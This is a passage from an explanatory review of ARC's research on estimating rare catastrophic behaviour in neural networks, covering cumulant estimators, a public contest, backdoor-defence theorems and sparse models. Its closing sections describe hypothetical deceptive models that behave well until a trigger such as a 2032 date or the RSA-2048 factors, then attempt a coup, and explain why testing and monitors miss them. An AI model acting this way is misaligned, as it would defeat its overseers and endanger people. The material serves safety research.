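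Wide layers make this problem much smaller, because a neuron that adds up hundreds of weakly related outputs receives an approximately Gaussian input. Tracking higher cumulants corrects for much of the remaining error. The algorithm keeps cumulants up to order K and drops the rest. Its mean squared error shrinks like 1/n^K as the width n grows, but the number of cumulants grows like n^K. At width 256, the second-order cumulants have about 65,000 entries, the third-order 17 million and the fourth-order 4.3 billion. A factorized version of the algorithm stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly, which makes it faster by a factor of about n when K is 3 or more.

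Truncating the polynomial causes a much larger error when the same neuron appears twice in a cumulant. Two different neurons in a random network of width 256 typically have a correlation of around 1/16, so the first term that the quadratic omits is about 10^-7. A neuron's correlation with itself is 1, and the quadratic then gives a variance of 0.330 instead of 0.341, a 3% error that does not shrink with width. ARC corrects this by also approximating powers of the activation function, which gives the variances directly. When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one summary number from the next order up. When ARC removed both adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

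### How it compares with sampling

For a network of fixed depth and width n, the best version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes about n times as long, because it needs about 1/ε² runs of the network at n² operations each. ARC proved the n/ε² bound for polynomial activation functions and expects it to hold for others. The full saving applies only when ε² is of order 1/n² or smaller, which at width 256 is roughly the accuracy of 65,000 or more samples. For less accurate estimates, the proof shows only that the basic version is about as fast as sampling.

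The experiments used ReLU and ordinary widths. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) computed the true averages with about 17 billion samples per network and compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations. At width 256, the factorized versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that some of the four-layer estimates matched sampling's error with fewer than 1/100 as many operations. The algorithms often ran slower than sampling because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize them for hardware.

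The advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling. ARC conjectures that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of one run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Going from 4 hidden layers to 32 at a fixed width would therefore make the third-order bound 512 times larger. Nobody knows how to match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width, or when the network stays narrow and the required error keeps shrinking. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

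The results on rare events are the most relevant to catastrophe probabilities. ARC made networks of width 256 output 1 if a certain sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, then estimated how often the output was 1. The third-order algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 sampled runs. With that many samples, sampling does worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller than that, around two in a million, and it beat every other method ARC tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

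This is a real advance on sampling, but the rare event is unusually easy to estimate. It occurs when a sum of many weakly related terms falls in the tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution, which the low-order cumulants describe well. Nobody has designed the terms to take extreme values together. In the missed catastrophes described earlier, a shared mechanism triggered the conditions together, and there is no particular reason to expect such a mechanism in a random network.

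The main reason for expecting low-order cumulants to suffice no longer holds once weights are trained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for MLPs with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained, because that layer can make the low-order cumulants small compared with the high-order ones. Unlike the method for random weights, ARC's partial solution for these networks needs advice, which supplies the missing information as tables of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial. If the hidden layer is large enough compared with 1/ε², all the tables that the estimator needs fit into the advice. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from these tables, which ARC can do by brute force only when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input.

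### Products of random functions

ARC also has average-case results for problems that have little to do with neural networks. One problem is to estimate the probability that a random direction in n-dimensional space lies within 90 degrees of each of k other random directions. This is also the probability that a one-layer ReLU network with random weights outputs only zeros. Each of the k conditions holds half the time, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 2^-k.

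Two of the directions usually won't be exactly at right angles. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, the chance of satisfying both conditions is 0.26594 instead of 0.25. ARC's method writes each condition as a function that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. It multiplies these functions together one at a time, replacing the result after each multiplication with the closest low-degree polynomial, and then computes the exact average of the final polynomial. In this example, if the space has many dimensions, linear approximations to the two functions already give 0.26592.

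The same approach also estimates the fraction of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula, and the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s (the permanent is like a determinant, but without the minus signs). ARC reports that its algorithm is competitive with sampling in each case.

These successes depend heavily on the distribution. ARC's method for half-spaces (the regions that the conditions define) assumes that all directions are equally likely. ARC believes it can also handle one simple way of favouring a particular direction. It has no solution for directions drawn from an arbitrary Gaussian distribution or chosen by a learning algorithm.

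### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, opened the problem of random MLPs to outsiders. Contestants submit an algorithm that takes a network's weights and uses a limited number of operations to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC concedes that its own methods "break down as the depth grows", but says it strongly expects the best possible algorithms for the task to avoid sampling entirely.

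The first full round, which AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced in June, used networks with 32 layers of width 256. The budget of 272 billion operations was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of such a network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance.

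The contest has no final result yet. Phase 2 accepts submissions until 17 October 2026. When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on networks that contestants had not seen.

The most detailed account of Phase 1 is *A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey that one contestant compiled with the help of a language model. It covers the methods that contestants chose to publish. It reports that the gain from using third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the algorithm also became unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. Another contestant found that multiplying a second-order estimate by 0.992 worked as well as tracking third-order cumulants at this depth, with 1/500 of the compute, but nobody has derived the 0.992 factor from theory.

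A ReLU neuron switches on when its input rises above zero. The survey found that neurons whose inputs are close to zero tend to switch on together, and that this tendency grows in deeper layers, which helps explain why depth is so damaging. Even an untrained deep network therefore builds up correlations that its low-order cumulants describe poorly, and an algorithm that treats the neurons as nearly independent does not account for them.

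Many of the strongest published entries ran the network on a fixed set of about 66,000 inputs, spread as evenly as possible over all directions. In an update to the survey, jamesrahenry (2026) describes an improved cumulant method from Team Puffi that reduced the last layer's mean squared error by 77% compared with ARC's third-order algorithm. Its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread inputs. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, another entrant writes that most of their work went into the analytic approach "and it was the wrong branch".

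In Phase 1, less than two months of competition for cash prizes produced no published mechanistic estimator that was good enough for these networks. This doesn't refute the average-case MSP, which claims only that such an estimator exists. Large language models are much wider than they are deep, so depth may be a smaller obstacle for them than the effect of training on their weights.

### What an average says about a selected network

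Suppose an estimator has a mean squared error of m over some distribution of networks. By Markov's inequality, at most 1/k of the networks have a squared error of km or more. If a larger fraction did, those networks alone would make the average exceed m.

This bound is useful for a network drawn at random. If the typical error (the square root of m) is 10^-9, then at most one network in a million has an error of 10^-6 or more. But developers deploy trained networks, whose weights are extremely rare under the random distribution, and the average error can be small even if the errors on those weights are large.

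The bound weakens quickly with selection. If the selected networks make up a fraction p of the distribution, their mean squared error can be as high as m/p. ARC's 10-parameter network, which finds the larger of two numbers, has about 40 bits of surprise by ARC's accounting, equivalent to selecting about one network in 10^12. A typical error of 10^-6 over random networks would then allow a typical error of about 1 over the selected ones, which guarantees nothing about a probability because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A more accurate estimator could make up for the selection, but with running time proportional to 1/ε², it would take 10^12 times as long. For a network with 432 parameters, the increase in running time would presumably be far larger.

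Markov's inequality gives a worst-case bound, and the actual errors could be much smaller. If the estimator's errors followed a bell curve, the worst of 10^12 networks would be about seven standard deviations out. Errors may well behave this way in most random networks, where they come from many small and unrelated terms. For an estimate to be off by a million standard deviations, a great many of those terms would have to push it in the same direction. ARC would argue from the no-coincidence principle that this cannot happen without a reason, which an estimator could use as advice. Without that principle, a developer knows only the average error, which does not rule out large errors in the very networks that training selects.

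A better choice of distribution would help. Train-and-explain averages over the random seeds of a training run, so a developer who trains one model with a fresh seed draws at random from the distribution that the guarantee covers. The chance that this model's squared error is at least 100 times the mean would be at most 1%. If the developer trains 100 models and then chooses among them, the 1% bound applies only to errors of at least 10,000 times the mean. This weaker guarantee would still be worth having. But ARC has no such result for realistic training, and the result would not cover somebody who searched through seeds for a model on which the estimator fails.

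One could also try a distribution broad enough to include every network. ARC considers random computer programs, each cut off after a million steps, and notes that an estimator with an average-case guarantee over them must eventually converge to the right answer for every program. But this may take a long time. A particular 100-bit program has a probability of 2^-100, so the guarantee means little for that program until the estimator has done about 2^100 times the usual work.

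### Turning worst cases into average ones

ARC hopes to avoid the problem of selection by choosing a distribution that suits the trained network. A trained network is highly atypical of networks with random weights, but it might be typical of some more structured distribution. If advice could describe that distribution, an average-case estimator designed for it should work on the trained network.

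The idea comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A random string has very high Kolmogorov complexity even though it has no interesting structure. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the structure. Informally, it is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string looks like a random member. For a random string, that set is all strings of the same length, so the sophistication is close to zero. The Alignment Research Center suspects that something like sophistication, with limits on the program's running time, is behind every failure of a mechanistic estimator.

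For example, suppose somebody copies one neuron's incoming weights to another neuron in the same layer of a random network of width 256. The correlation between the two neurons is now 1 instead of about 1/16. A second-order algorithm still applies its quadratic approximation to the pair, so it underestimates the covariance of their outputs by 3%, and making the network wider does not reduce this error.

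The copying that misled the estimator also shortens the network's description. With 16 bits per weight, a neuron's incoming weights normally take 4,096 bits, but 8 bits are enough to specify which of the 256 neurons to copy. The network is typical of the distribution that draws the other neurons at random and then makes the copy. An estimator that uses this shorter description can calculate the covariance exactly, as it already does for each neuron's covariance with itself.

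ARC's proposal, stated for programs rather than networks, generalises this in two steps. An efficient compression of a program is a significantly shorter program that quickly rebuilds the original and then runs it. First, ARC would find an estimator that works without advice on every program that has no efficient compression. Second, it would give the estimator an efficient compression as advice for every other program. The estimator would check that the compression produces the program, then analyse the compression instead.

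Unlike some of the advice that ARC allows elsewhere, this advice can be partly checked. Anyone can confirm that a compression rebuilds the network, but it is hard to confirm that no further compression is possible. A dishonest developer could produce some of the weights with a pseudorandom generator, then offer a description that looks complete but omits important structure.

The first step is also a long way off. An estimator for every incompressible program would have to handle a huge variety of distributions, and ARC cannot yet handle half-spaces with an arbitrary Gaussian distribution. ARC thinks solving the average case for random recurrent networks would be a major advance, since these networks apply the same weights repeatedly and can imitate any computer program.

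### Weights behind a one-way function

ARC does not think the proposal works quite as stated. Its counterexample uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Suppose a model stores a 1,000-bit string w, computes u = f(w), where f is a one-way function that permutes the 1,000-bit strings, and then uses u as its real weights. Suppose also that the second half of u is all zeros. The first 500 bits of u are then enough to determine both u and w, but recovering w from them requires inverting f. So w may have no efficient compression even though the model has an obvious structure.

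This counterexample does not threaten the no-coincidence conjecture, because the advice can include the fact that the second half of u is zero, and an estimator can confirm this by computing f(w). ARC therefore suggests compressing the output of the one-way function instead of the weights. But a network computes many intermediate quantities, and the useful structure could be in any of them. If the advice can describe structure in anything the network computes, the claim that there is always something to compress comes close to the claim that there is always an explanation.

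### Compression if the conjecture is false

The proposal assumes that any structure that misleads an estimator also allows an efficient compression. A counting argument shows that, for reversible circuits, this assumption is false if the conjecture is false.

Suppose that every circuit satisfying P had an efficient compression at least ten bits shorter than the plain list of its gates. A verifier could then take such a compression as advice and run it to check that it produces the circuit. If the list takes m bits, there are about 2^m possible circuits and fewer than 2^(m−9) programs of at most m − 10 bits, so fewer than 0.2% of random circuits could have a compression that short. The verifier would accept every circuit that satisfies P and reject more than 99% of random ones, which is enough to make the conjecture true.

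If the conjecture is false, there are infinitely many circuits that satisfy P and that no fast program can shorten by even ten bits. ARC's estimator for incompressible programs would have to handle these circuits without advice. The correct estimate for each is exactly zero, whereas the default for a circuit with no visible structure is 2^-n. If a fast estimator returned zero on all of them and a non-zero value on nearly all random circuits, the verifier could run it alongside its compression test, and the conjecture would be true. For reversible circuits, the compression proposal therefore doesn't avoid the problems a refutation would cause.

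The compression assumption could fail even if the conjecture holds, because one-way functions may produce circuits that satisfy P and have a short explanation but no efficient compression. Relying on compression is therefore riskier than relying on the conjecture.

For trained networks, the proposal depends only on the narrower claim that the structures training builds are compressible, which could be true even if the conjecture is false for circuits. Rerunning the training program is too slow to count as an efficient compression, so ARC wants a longer description that runs quickly and is updated at every training step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step.

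ARC has an algorithm for part of the base case, covering networks that are wide and not too deep. It has none for the inductive step, which it calls much more difficult. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman writes that he is unsure whether a process running alongside training would have enough time to find a compression, even where one exists.

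## Restricting the architecture or the training process

An average-case guarantee may not apply to the particular network a developer has trained. A developer who wants a guarantee about every network in some class can instead make the class smaller by refusing to train or deploy anything outside it. The conjecture could then be false for circuits in general without undermining that guarantee, as long as the unexplained networks all fall outside the class.

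### Explaining the network as it trains

The mildest restriction, train-and-explain, allows a developer to deploy a network only if an explaining algorithm observed its whole training run. This rules out weights downloaded from somebody else, but it does not restrict the architecture, size or training data.

The main reason to observe training is that structure may be easy to notice when training adds it but infeasible to find afterwards. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also wants the explanation to be at most a constant factor longer than the network, so that each training step can update the explanation about as quickly as the weights. ARC argues that this length should be enough because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain much more independent structure than its own size. That argument relies on the no-coincidence principle, so it would be weak if the conjecture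 were false.

If the explaining algorithm takes as long as training does, the overhead is 100%, which ARC calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". The formal claim allows any constant factor, so an overhead of 1,000% would satisfy it too. A training step takes about as much compute as three plain runs of the network, so for a training run on ten billion examples, a 100% overhead is equivalent to about thirty billion runs. A developer who used all of that compute to test the finished network, and saw no catastrophe, could put the catastrophe probability below one in ten billion at 95% confidence, so an explanation that takes as much compute has to improve on that bound.

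For reversible circuits, restricting how the circuits are produced makes the conjecture true, but only trivially. If developers use only circuits that a fast training program generates from 64-bit seeds, the seed can again serve as the advice. The verifier V then accepts every circuit the program generates that satisfies P, and it accepts at most 2^64 circuits of any given size, a negligible share of random circuits at n = 20.

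However, V also accepts every circuit the program produces that violates P. The seed shows where a circuit came from but gives no reason to expect P to hold. An estimator needs such a reason because the same training program can produce safe networks from some seeds and dangerous networks from others, with equally complete records for both.

Under ARC's rule, the advice should leave out randomness that arose by accident but report unusual randomness that training selected, even without a checkable reason for it. The rule is safe if accidental deviations are always small, and ARC expects them to be small because of the no-coincidence principle. If the conjecture is false, a network could have a large deviation that training did not select for and that has no short description. Train-and-explain would then still work only if training never, or very rarely, produces such networks.

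### Limiting the class of functions

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees about defending against backdoors that hold for every function in a restricted class. A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger, and normally on almost all other inputs. The defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, and does not have to estimate how often it occurs. The defender also does not have to decide whether a model has a backdoor without seeing any particular input, which earlier work by Goldwasser and colleagues had shown can be infeasible.

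The guarantees come from a game about functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to tell which. The defender can read the function's full description.

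The order of the first two steps is essential. For example, in the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who knew x* in advance could choose f to output 1 on x* and f* to output 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, so no defender could do better than guess.

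When the trigger is random, the defender's chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, the functions that output 1 for every number above some threshold have VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can keep its probability of losing proportional to ε times the VC dimension, and that no defender can do much better. Defence is therefore reliable when ε is small compared with one over the VC dimension.

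The defender wins by repeatedly relearning the function. In each round, the defender runs the function on random inputs, learns a new function from the results, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. The defender uses few enough inputs that the chance of including one where f and f* differ is at most 20%, so the new function usually resembles f, even when the defender holds f*. After many rounds, the defender takes a majority vote. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is 10^-7, each round uses about two million inputs, and a defender who runs a few thousand rounds loses at most about 0.15% of the time.

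This would still be a poor filter for a popular model. In this example, the proof allows false alarms on up to 0.1% of ordinary inputs, which is up to a million a day for a model used a billion times a day. The strategy also takes exponential time.

The condition on ε is easier to meet. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters, so a network with 100 billion parameters needs ε to be well below 10^-11. If the backdoor changed the model's behaviour more often than that, the difference would probably show up during training, and training would remove it. (This assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters.)

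Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with limited time can use the same method of relearning and voting for any class that is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. In such a class, a fast algorithm can use random examples of any function to produce, with high probability, a close approximation to it. Some classes have a fast defence even though they are not efficiently learnable. In a large set of random functions, for example, any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* that is close enough to f. The defender wins easily, although no fast algorithm can learn these functions from examples.

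Decision trees are a more natural class where defence is faster than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it reads next, until it reaches a leaf that contains the output. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to run the tree once and flag the input if it reaches a very deep leaf, meaning one that takes many bits to reach.

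Suppose, for example, that the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^-60. A leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2^-k of inputs, so fewer than one input in a million reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more. Any input that gives the same answers as the trigger along both the path it follows in f and the path it follows in f* also makes f and f* differ. Since they differ on at most 2^-60 of inputs, the two paths must contain at least 60 questions between them. The trigger is random, so its path in f almost certainly has fewer than 30 questions, which means its path in f* has more than 30. A defender who flags every leaf at depth 30 or more will therefore almost always be right.

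This defence is mechanistic because it uses how the tree computes its output and does not run the tree on any other inputs. But small decision trees cannot do much. A tree that determines whether 60 bits contain an odd number of 1s needs 2^60 leaves, whereas a circuit needs only 59 gates.

A defence that flags an input when it gives some gate a rare combination of values fails even for Boolean formulas, which combine bits with ANDs and ORs. Thomas Read found a formula whose output differs from a harmless one's on a single input, the trigger, yet every gate in it receives each combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs. The defence would therefore miss the trigger. An equivalent formula does contain a gate that behaves unusually on the trigger, so a defence might have to rewrite the formula first.

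For circuits in general, Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's output on the trigger alone so that no polynomial-time defender will do noticeably better than guessing. Circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so restricting the class only helps if the restriction excludes much of what networks can do. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction, but finds it more plausible that training would hide things in a looser sense. The defender could win easily if it had the attacker's secret key, and ARC hopes that a record of the training run would help in a similar way.

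None of these theorems relies on the no-coincidence conjecture, so they would all still hold if it were false. Their weakness is that they assume a random trigger. If a model behaved well only when it classified its situation as training, its trigger would depend on its own reasoning. Relearning such a model could also reproduce the problem, because learning produced it.

### Sparse architectures

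A developer could also choose an architecture that makes explanations easier to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

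The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could do the task while everything else stayed fixed at its average activity. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary dense models with the same training loss. One of them, with nine connections, determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In it, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the text.

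A second example shows that such an explanation can be used to predict a failure. One model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. A developer would want to find rare failures this way, but here a person first had to study the mechanism, which took roughly a day for each task.

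Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. They have not scaled sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping them interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, suggests that making models larger as well as sparser may make them both capable and interpretable. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between the two, but Gao and colleagues think it infeasible to train frontier models this way because hardware handles scattered non-zero weights so inefficiently.

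Most of a sparse model also remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the removal matters. They then tested each rule on new text. It passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere undid at most 25%. The table gives the share of non-zero weights whose rules passed reliably.

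| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, but even in the best case 85% of the non-zero weights have no reliable rule. Some of these weights have effects too small to measure, but even among the weights with large effects in the sparse models, only about a quarter have a reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, and an estimator would need more information than that.

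Restricting activity instead of weights seems much more efficient. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer can be active at a time. They gave a language model a description of a neuron and asked it which passages would activate that neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one. According to a formula they fitted to 35 models, allowing 8 active neurons instead of 64 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider cancels this out.

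These numbers are encouraging for a tiny model, but they don't guarantee safety. In the main example from Korznikov and colleagues, 11 neurons reproduce 95% of the probability that the model gives to the word "eat" after a sentence about a hungry character. Without those neurons, the model still gives the word 20% of its original probability, so other neurons can partly produce the same output. A leftover of this size would hardly matter when explaining ordinary behaviour, but it could be far larger than the catastrophe probability that a developer wants to estimate.

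Sparsity does not exclude unexplained networks either. ARC's reversible circuits are sparse, because each gate reads only three bits. A few neurons with about 36 non-zero weights can imitate one such gate, so a circuit with n = 20 and 400 layers of 20 gates becomes a network with about 290,000 non-zero weights. The largest models that Gao and colleagues consider have far more non-zero weights but many fewer layers. If the conjecture is false, some sparse networks of this general kind have no short explanation, and sparsity would be useful only if sparse training tended to avoid them. Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

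### Training on the estimate

ARC would also like to change what training optimises. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's loss on examples. In mechanistic training, gradient descent would instead reduce a mechanistic estimate of the average loss over all inputs. Suppose a dangerous event has a probability of 10^-9 and a loss of 10^9, so that it adds 1 to the average loss. A training run on 100 million examples has a 90% chance of never including the event, in which case the weights are not adjusted to avoid it. An accurate mechanistic estimate would include the event's contribution to the average loss from the start.

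The Alignment Research Center has tried this on a small scale, using its estimator for wide random networks. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). ARC used the weights of two networks of different widths to estimate how far apart their outputs would be on average, then trained the student to reduce this estimate. The method did not outperform ordinary training. ARC presents it as a proof of concept, and it shows that gradient descent can reduce an estimate of this kind. But the estimator is designed for random weights, and ARC suspects that trained weights would require advice that changes with every training step. Mechanistic training would therefore probably face the same difficulties as train-and-explain.

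ARC's argument for mechanistic training does not require it to be more efficient than ordinary training. ARC expects the method to produce models that use their capacity differently, perhaps avoiding rare dangers but performing worse in other ways, in which case some loss of capability would be part of the design.

If the conjecture is false, mechanistic training has the advantage of not directly rewarding useful structure that nobody can explain, because good performance that the estimator cannot detect does not lower the estimated loss. Unexplained structure could still arise as a side effect, and it could raise the true catastrophe probability without raising the estimated probability. Mechanistic training therefore gives no worst-case guarantee unless the estimator is accurate on every network that training can reach, and that accuracy would be in doubt if the conjecture were false.

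### Rejecting models that depart from their estimates

A developer could leave training unchanged and reject any finished model whose measured behaviour differs from its estimate. This check does not depend on the conjecture, because it uses only measurements. It would catch many bad explanations, since the developer can compare estimates with measurements for thousands of common quantities, such as the accuracy on each kind of question or the average activity of each neuron.

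Rejecting models based on tests would not catch departures from the estimate that are too rare to measure, such as the earlier example of a true catastrophe probability of 10^-12 when the estimate is 10^-18. That model would pass a billion test runs 99.9% of the time, so if one model in 100 has a departure of this size, about one in 100 of the accepted models will too. Rejection can therefore guarantee only what the tests would guarantee without an estimator.

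The cost of rejecting models depends on how many fail. If the developer has to reject the models from half of all training runs, an acceptable model costs twice as much on average, and if it has to reject 99% of them, a hundred times as much. Training again with a new seed may not help if the architecture and the data tend to produce the same unexplained structure.

A stricter developer could reject every model that lacks an adequate explanation, regardless of test results. A strict enough standard for "adequate" would exclude unexplained networks by definition, so this policy would still work if the conjecture were false. At present it would also exclude nearly everything, including the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own network with 432 parameters. ARC researcher Mike Winer says that the full plan should lead to an aligned system with "a manageable alignment tax" (the extra resources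 needed to make a system safe), but nobody can measure that tax before the estimators exist.

### Whether developers would accept the cost

Developers compete on capability, so the burden of a restriction depends on how far behind it would put them. Suppose a developer's computing budget doubles every year. An overhead of 100% would put the developer one year behind an equally funded rival that ignored the restriction. Weight-sparse training, which takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, would put it seven to ten years behind. The overhead for an explanation also falls mainly on training, while a sparse model needs more compute every time somebody uses it. A developer might accept a 100% overhead for a real guarantee, but it is hard to imagine one voluntarily using weight-sparse training for its main product.

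Gao and colleagues suggest a way to use sparse models that takes less compute. A developer could keep its dense model and train a sparse one to match it on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those that concern deception or refusals. Trained maps called bridges translate activity between the two models. In early experiments, the researchers changed a single feature in the sparse model, such as one representing the type of quotation mark, and the translated change altered the dense model's output in the expected direction. This method could provide useful evidence about the dense model, but any guarantee would apply to the sparse model and extend to the dense one only where the two agree. If the developer checks their agreement on samples, it will miss rare disagreements.

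A developer would accept a restriction more readily if its rivals also had to accept it, but somebody would have to check that they all complied. An inspector can easily check sparsity by counting the zeros in the weights. An explanation built during training is much harder to check, and the inspector might need access to the training run itself. Train-and-explain would probably be the least burdensome of these restrictions if it worked, but it would also be among the hardest to enforce.

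## Giving up worst-case guarantees against deliberately hidden failures

A developer who finds all of these restrictions too burdensome could deploy an unrestricted model and stop claiming a worst-case guarantee. Tests and monitoring would still provide evidence about the model, but the developer would lose assurance against deliberately hidden failures, which are bad behaviours that the model or its builder has arranged to appear only under conditions that testing is unlikely to cover.

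Let p_D(M) be the catastrophe probability of a model M on inputs from a distribution D. Suppose M0 is harmless, and M1 gives the same outputs as M0 on every input that D can produce but causes a catastrophe under some condition that D never includes. Then p_D is zero for both models, and no number of tests on inputs from D can distinguish them. Only an analysis of the weights could do so in advance, and a worst-case guarantee would have ensured that such an analysis succeeds. The backdoor defences described earlier don't provide that guarantee, because they assume that the trigger is chosen at random.

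In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that checks the dates on the news articles it reads to see whether it is 2032 yet. Until then it does exactly what its developer wants. The developer could try changing the dates on old articles, but an intelligent model would probably notice other details that don't fit and conclude that it was being tested. When 2032 came, every copy of the model would change its behaviour at about the same time. ARC cares about probabilities that look negligible during testing because, as in this example, they can become very large when the inputs change.

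### A trigger that nobody can sample

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that even rough estimates would expose most deceptive models, because a deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for real deployment and take a catastrophic action. If this happened once in ten billion tests, the developer would probably never see it. But catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model hardly ever takes one by accident. If the harmless model's rate is 10^-20, the deceptive model's rate is ten billion times higher, and estimates that are wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction would still separate the two.

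In an older example from Christiano, the model never makes this mistake. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, but finding them is beyond today's computers. A model could behave well until it reads the correct factors and then attempt a coup. Eventually somebody will have enough computing power to factor the number, and the model will recognise the factors.

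No tester can produce this trigger, so testing cannot set off the hidden failure. If each factor has 1,024 bits, as is standard, a random 1,024-bit number has about a 10^-308 chance of being one of the two. A perfect estimator would therefore put the model's catastrophe probability at 10^-20, the accidental rate, plus something like 10^-308. The developer could not see the second term, which is the one that matters. Training the model to reduce the estimate would not remove the trigger either, because the trigger adds almost nothing to the estimate.

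This problem would exist even if the no-coincidence conjecture were true and every network had a perfect explanation. In a reply under Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), an ARC researcher lists small estimates being "lost in the noise" among the objections that worry them most. The simplest version of ARC's plan therefore would not have provided some of what a developer would give up if the conjecture were false.

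Hilton notes that one can specify a distribution without being able to sample from it, such as all inputs for which a cryptographic hash function returns a long string of zeros. A developer could likewise improve on that version by asking for the catastrophe probability on inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048. A good estimator would estimate what happens when the model's check for the factors succeeds, giving a probability near 1 for the treacherous model and near 0 for a harmless one. But somebody would first have to think of RSA-2048, or a search through the weights would have to find the check and identify it as important. The search would need an explanation of that part of the network, which may not exist if the conjecture is false.

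In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests another approach, asking about what the model is doing now. The estimator could estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated the current incident, though it would never report that a model is trying to take over. Christiano expects that chance to jump when a takeover attempt begins. This would work for the RSA-2048 trigger even if nobody had guessed it, provided that the explanation of the model covers the machinery the trigger sets off. He concedes that the approach would fail if the model could take over in a way that even an investigation would miss, and calls the idea "far from bulletproof".

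Mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs produced by unusual internal activity, also doesn't require predicting the trigger. Its weakness is false alarms, since new but harmless situations can cause unusual activity too. The ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi called this another of the most worrying objections.

### What failure-free tests support

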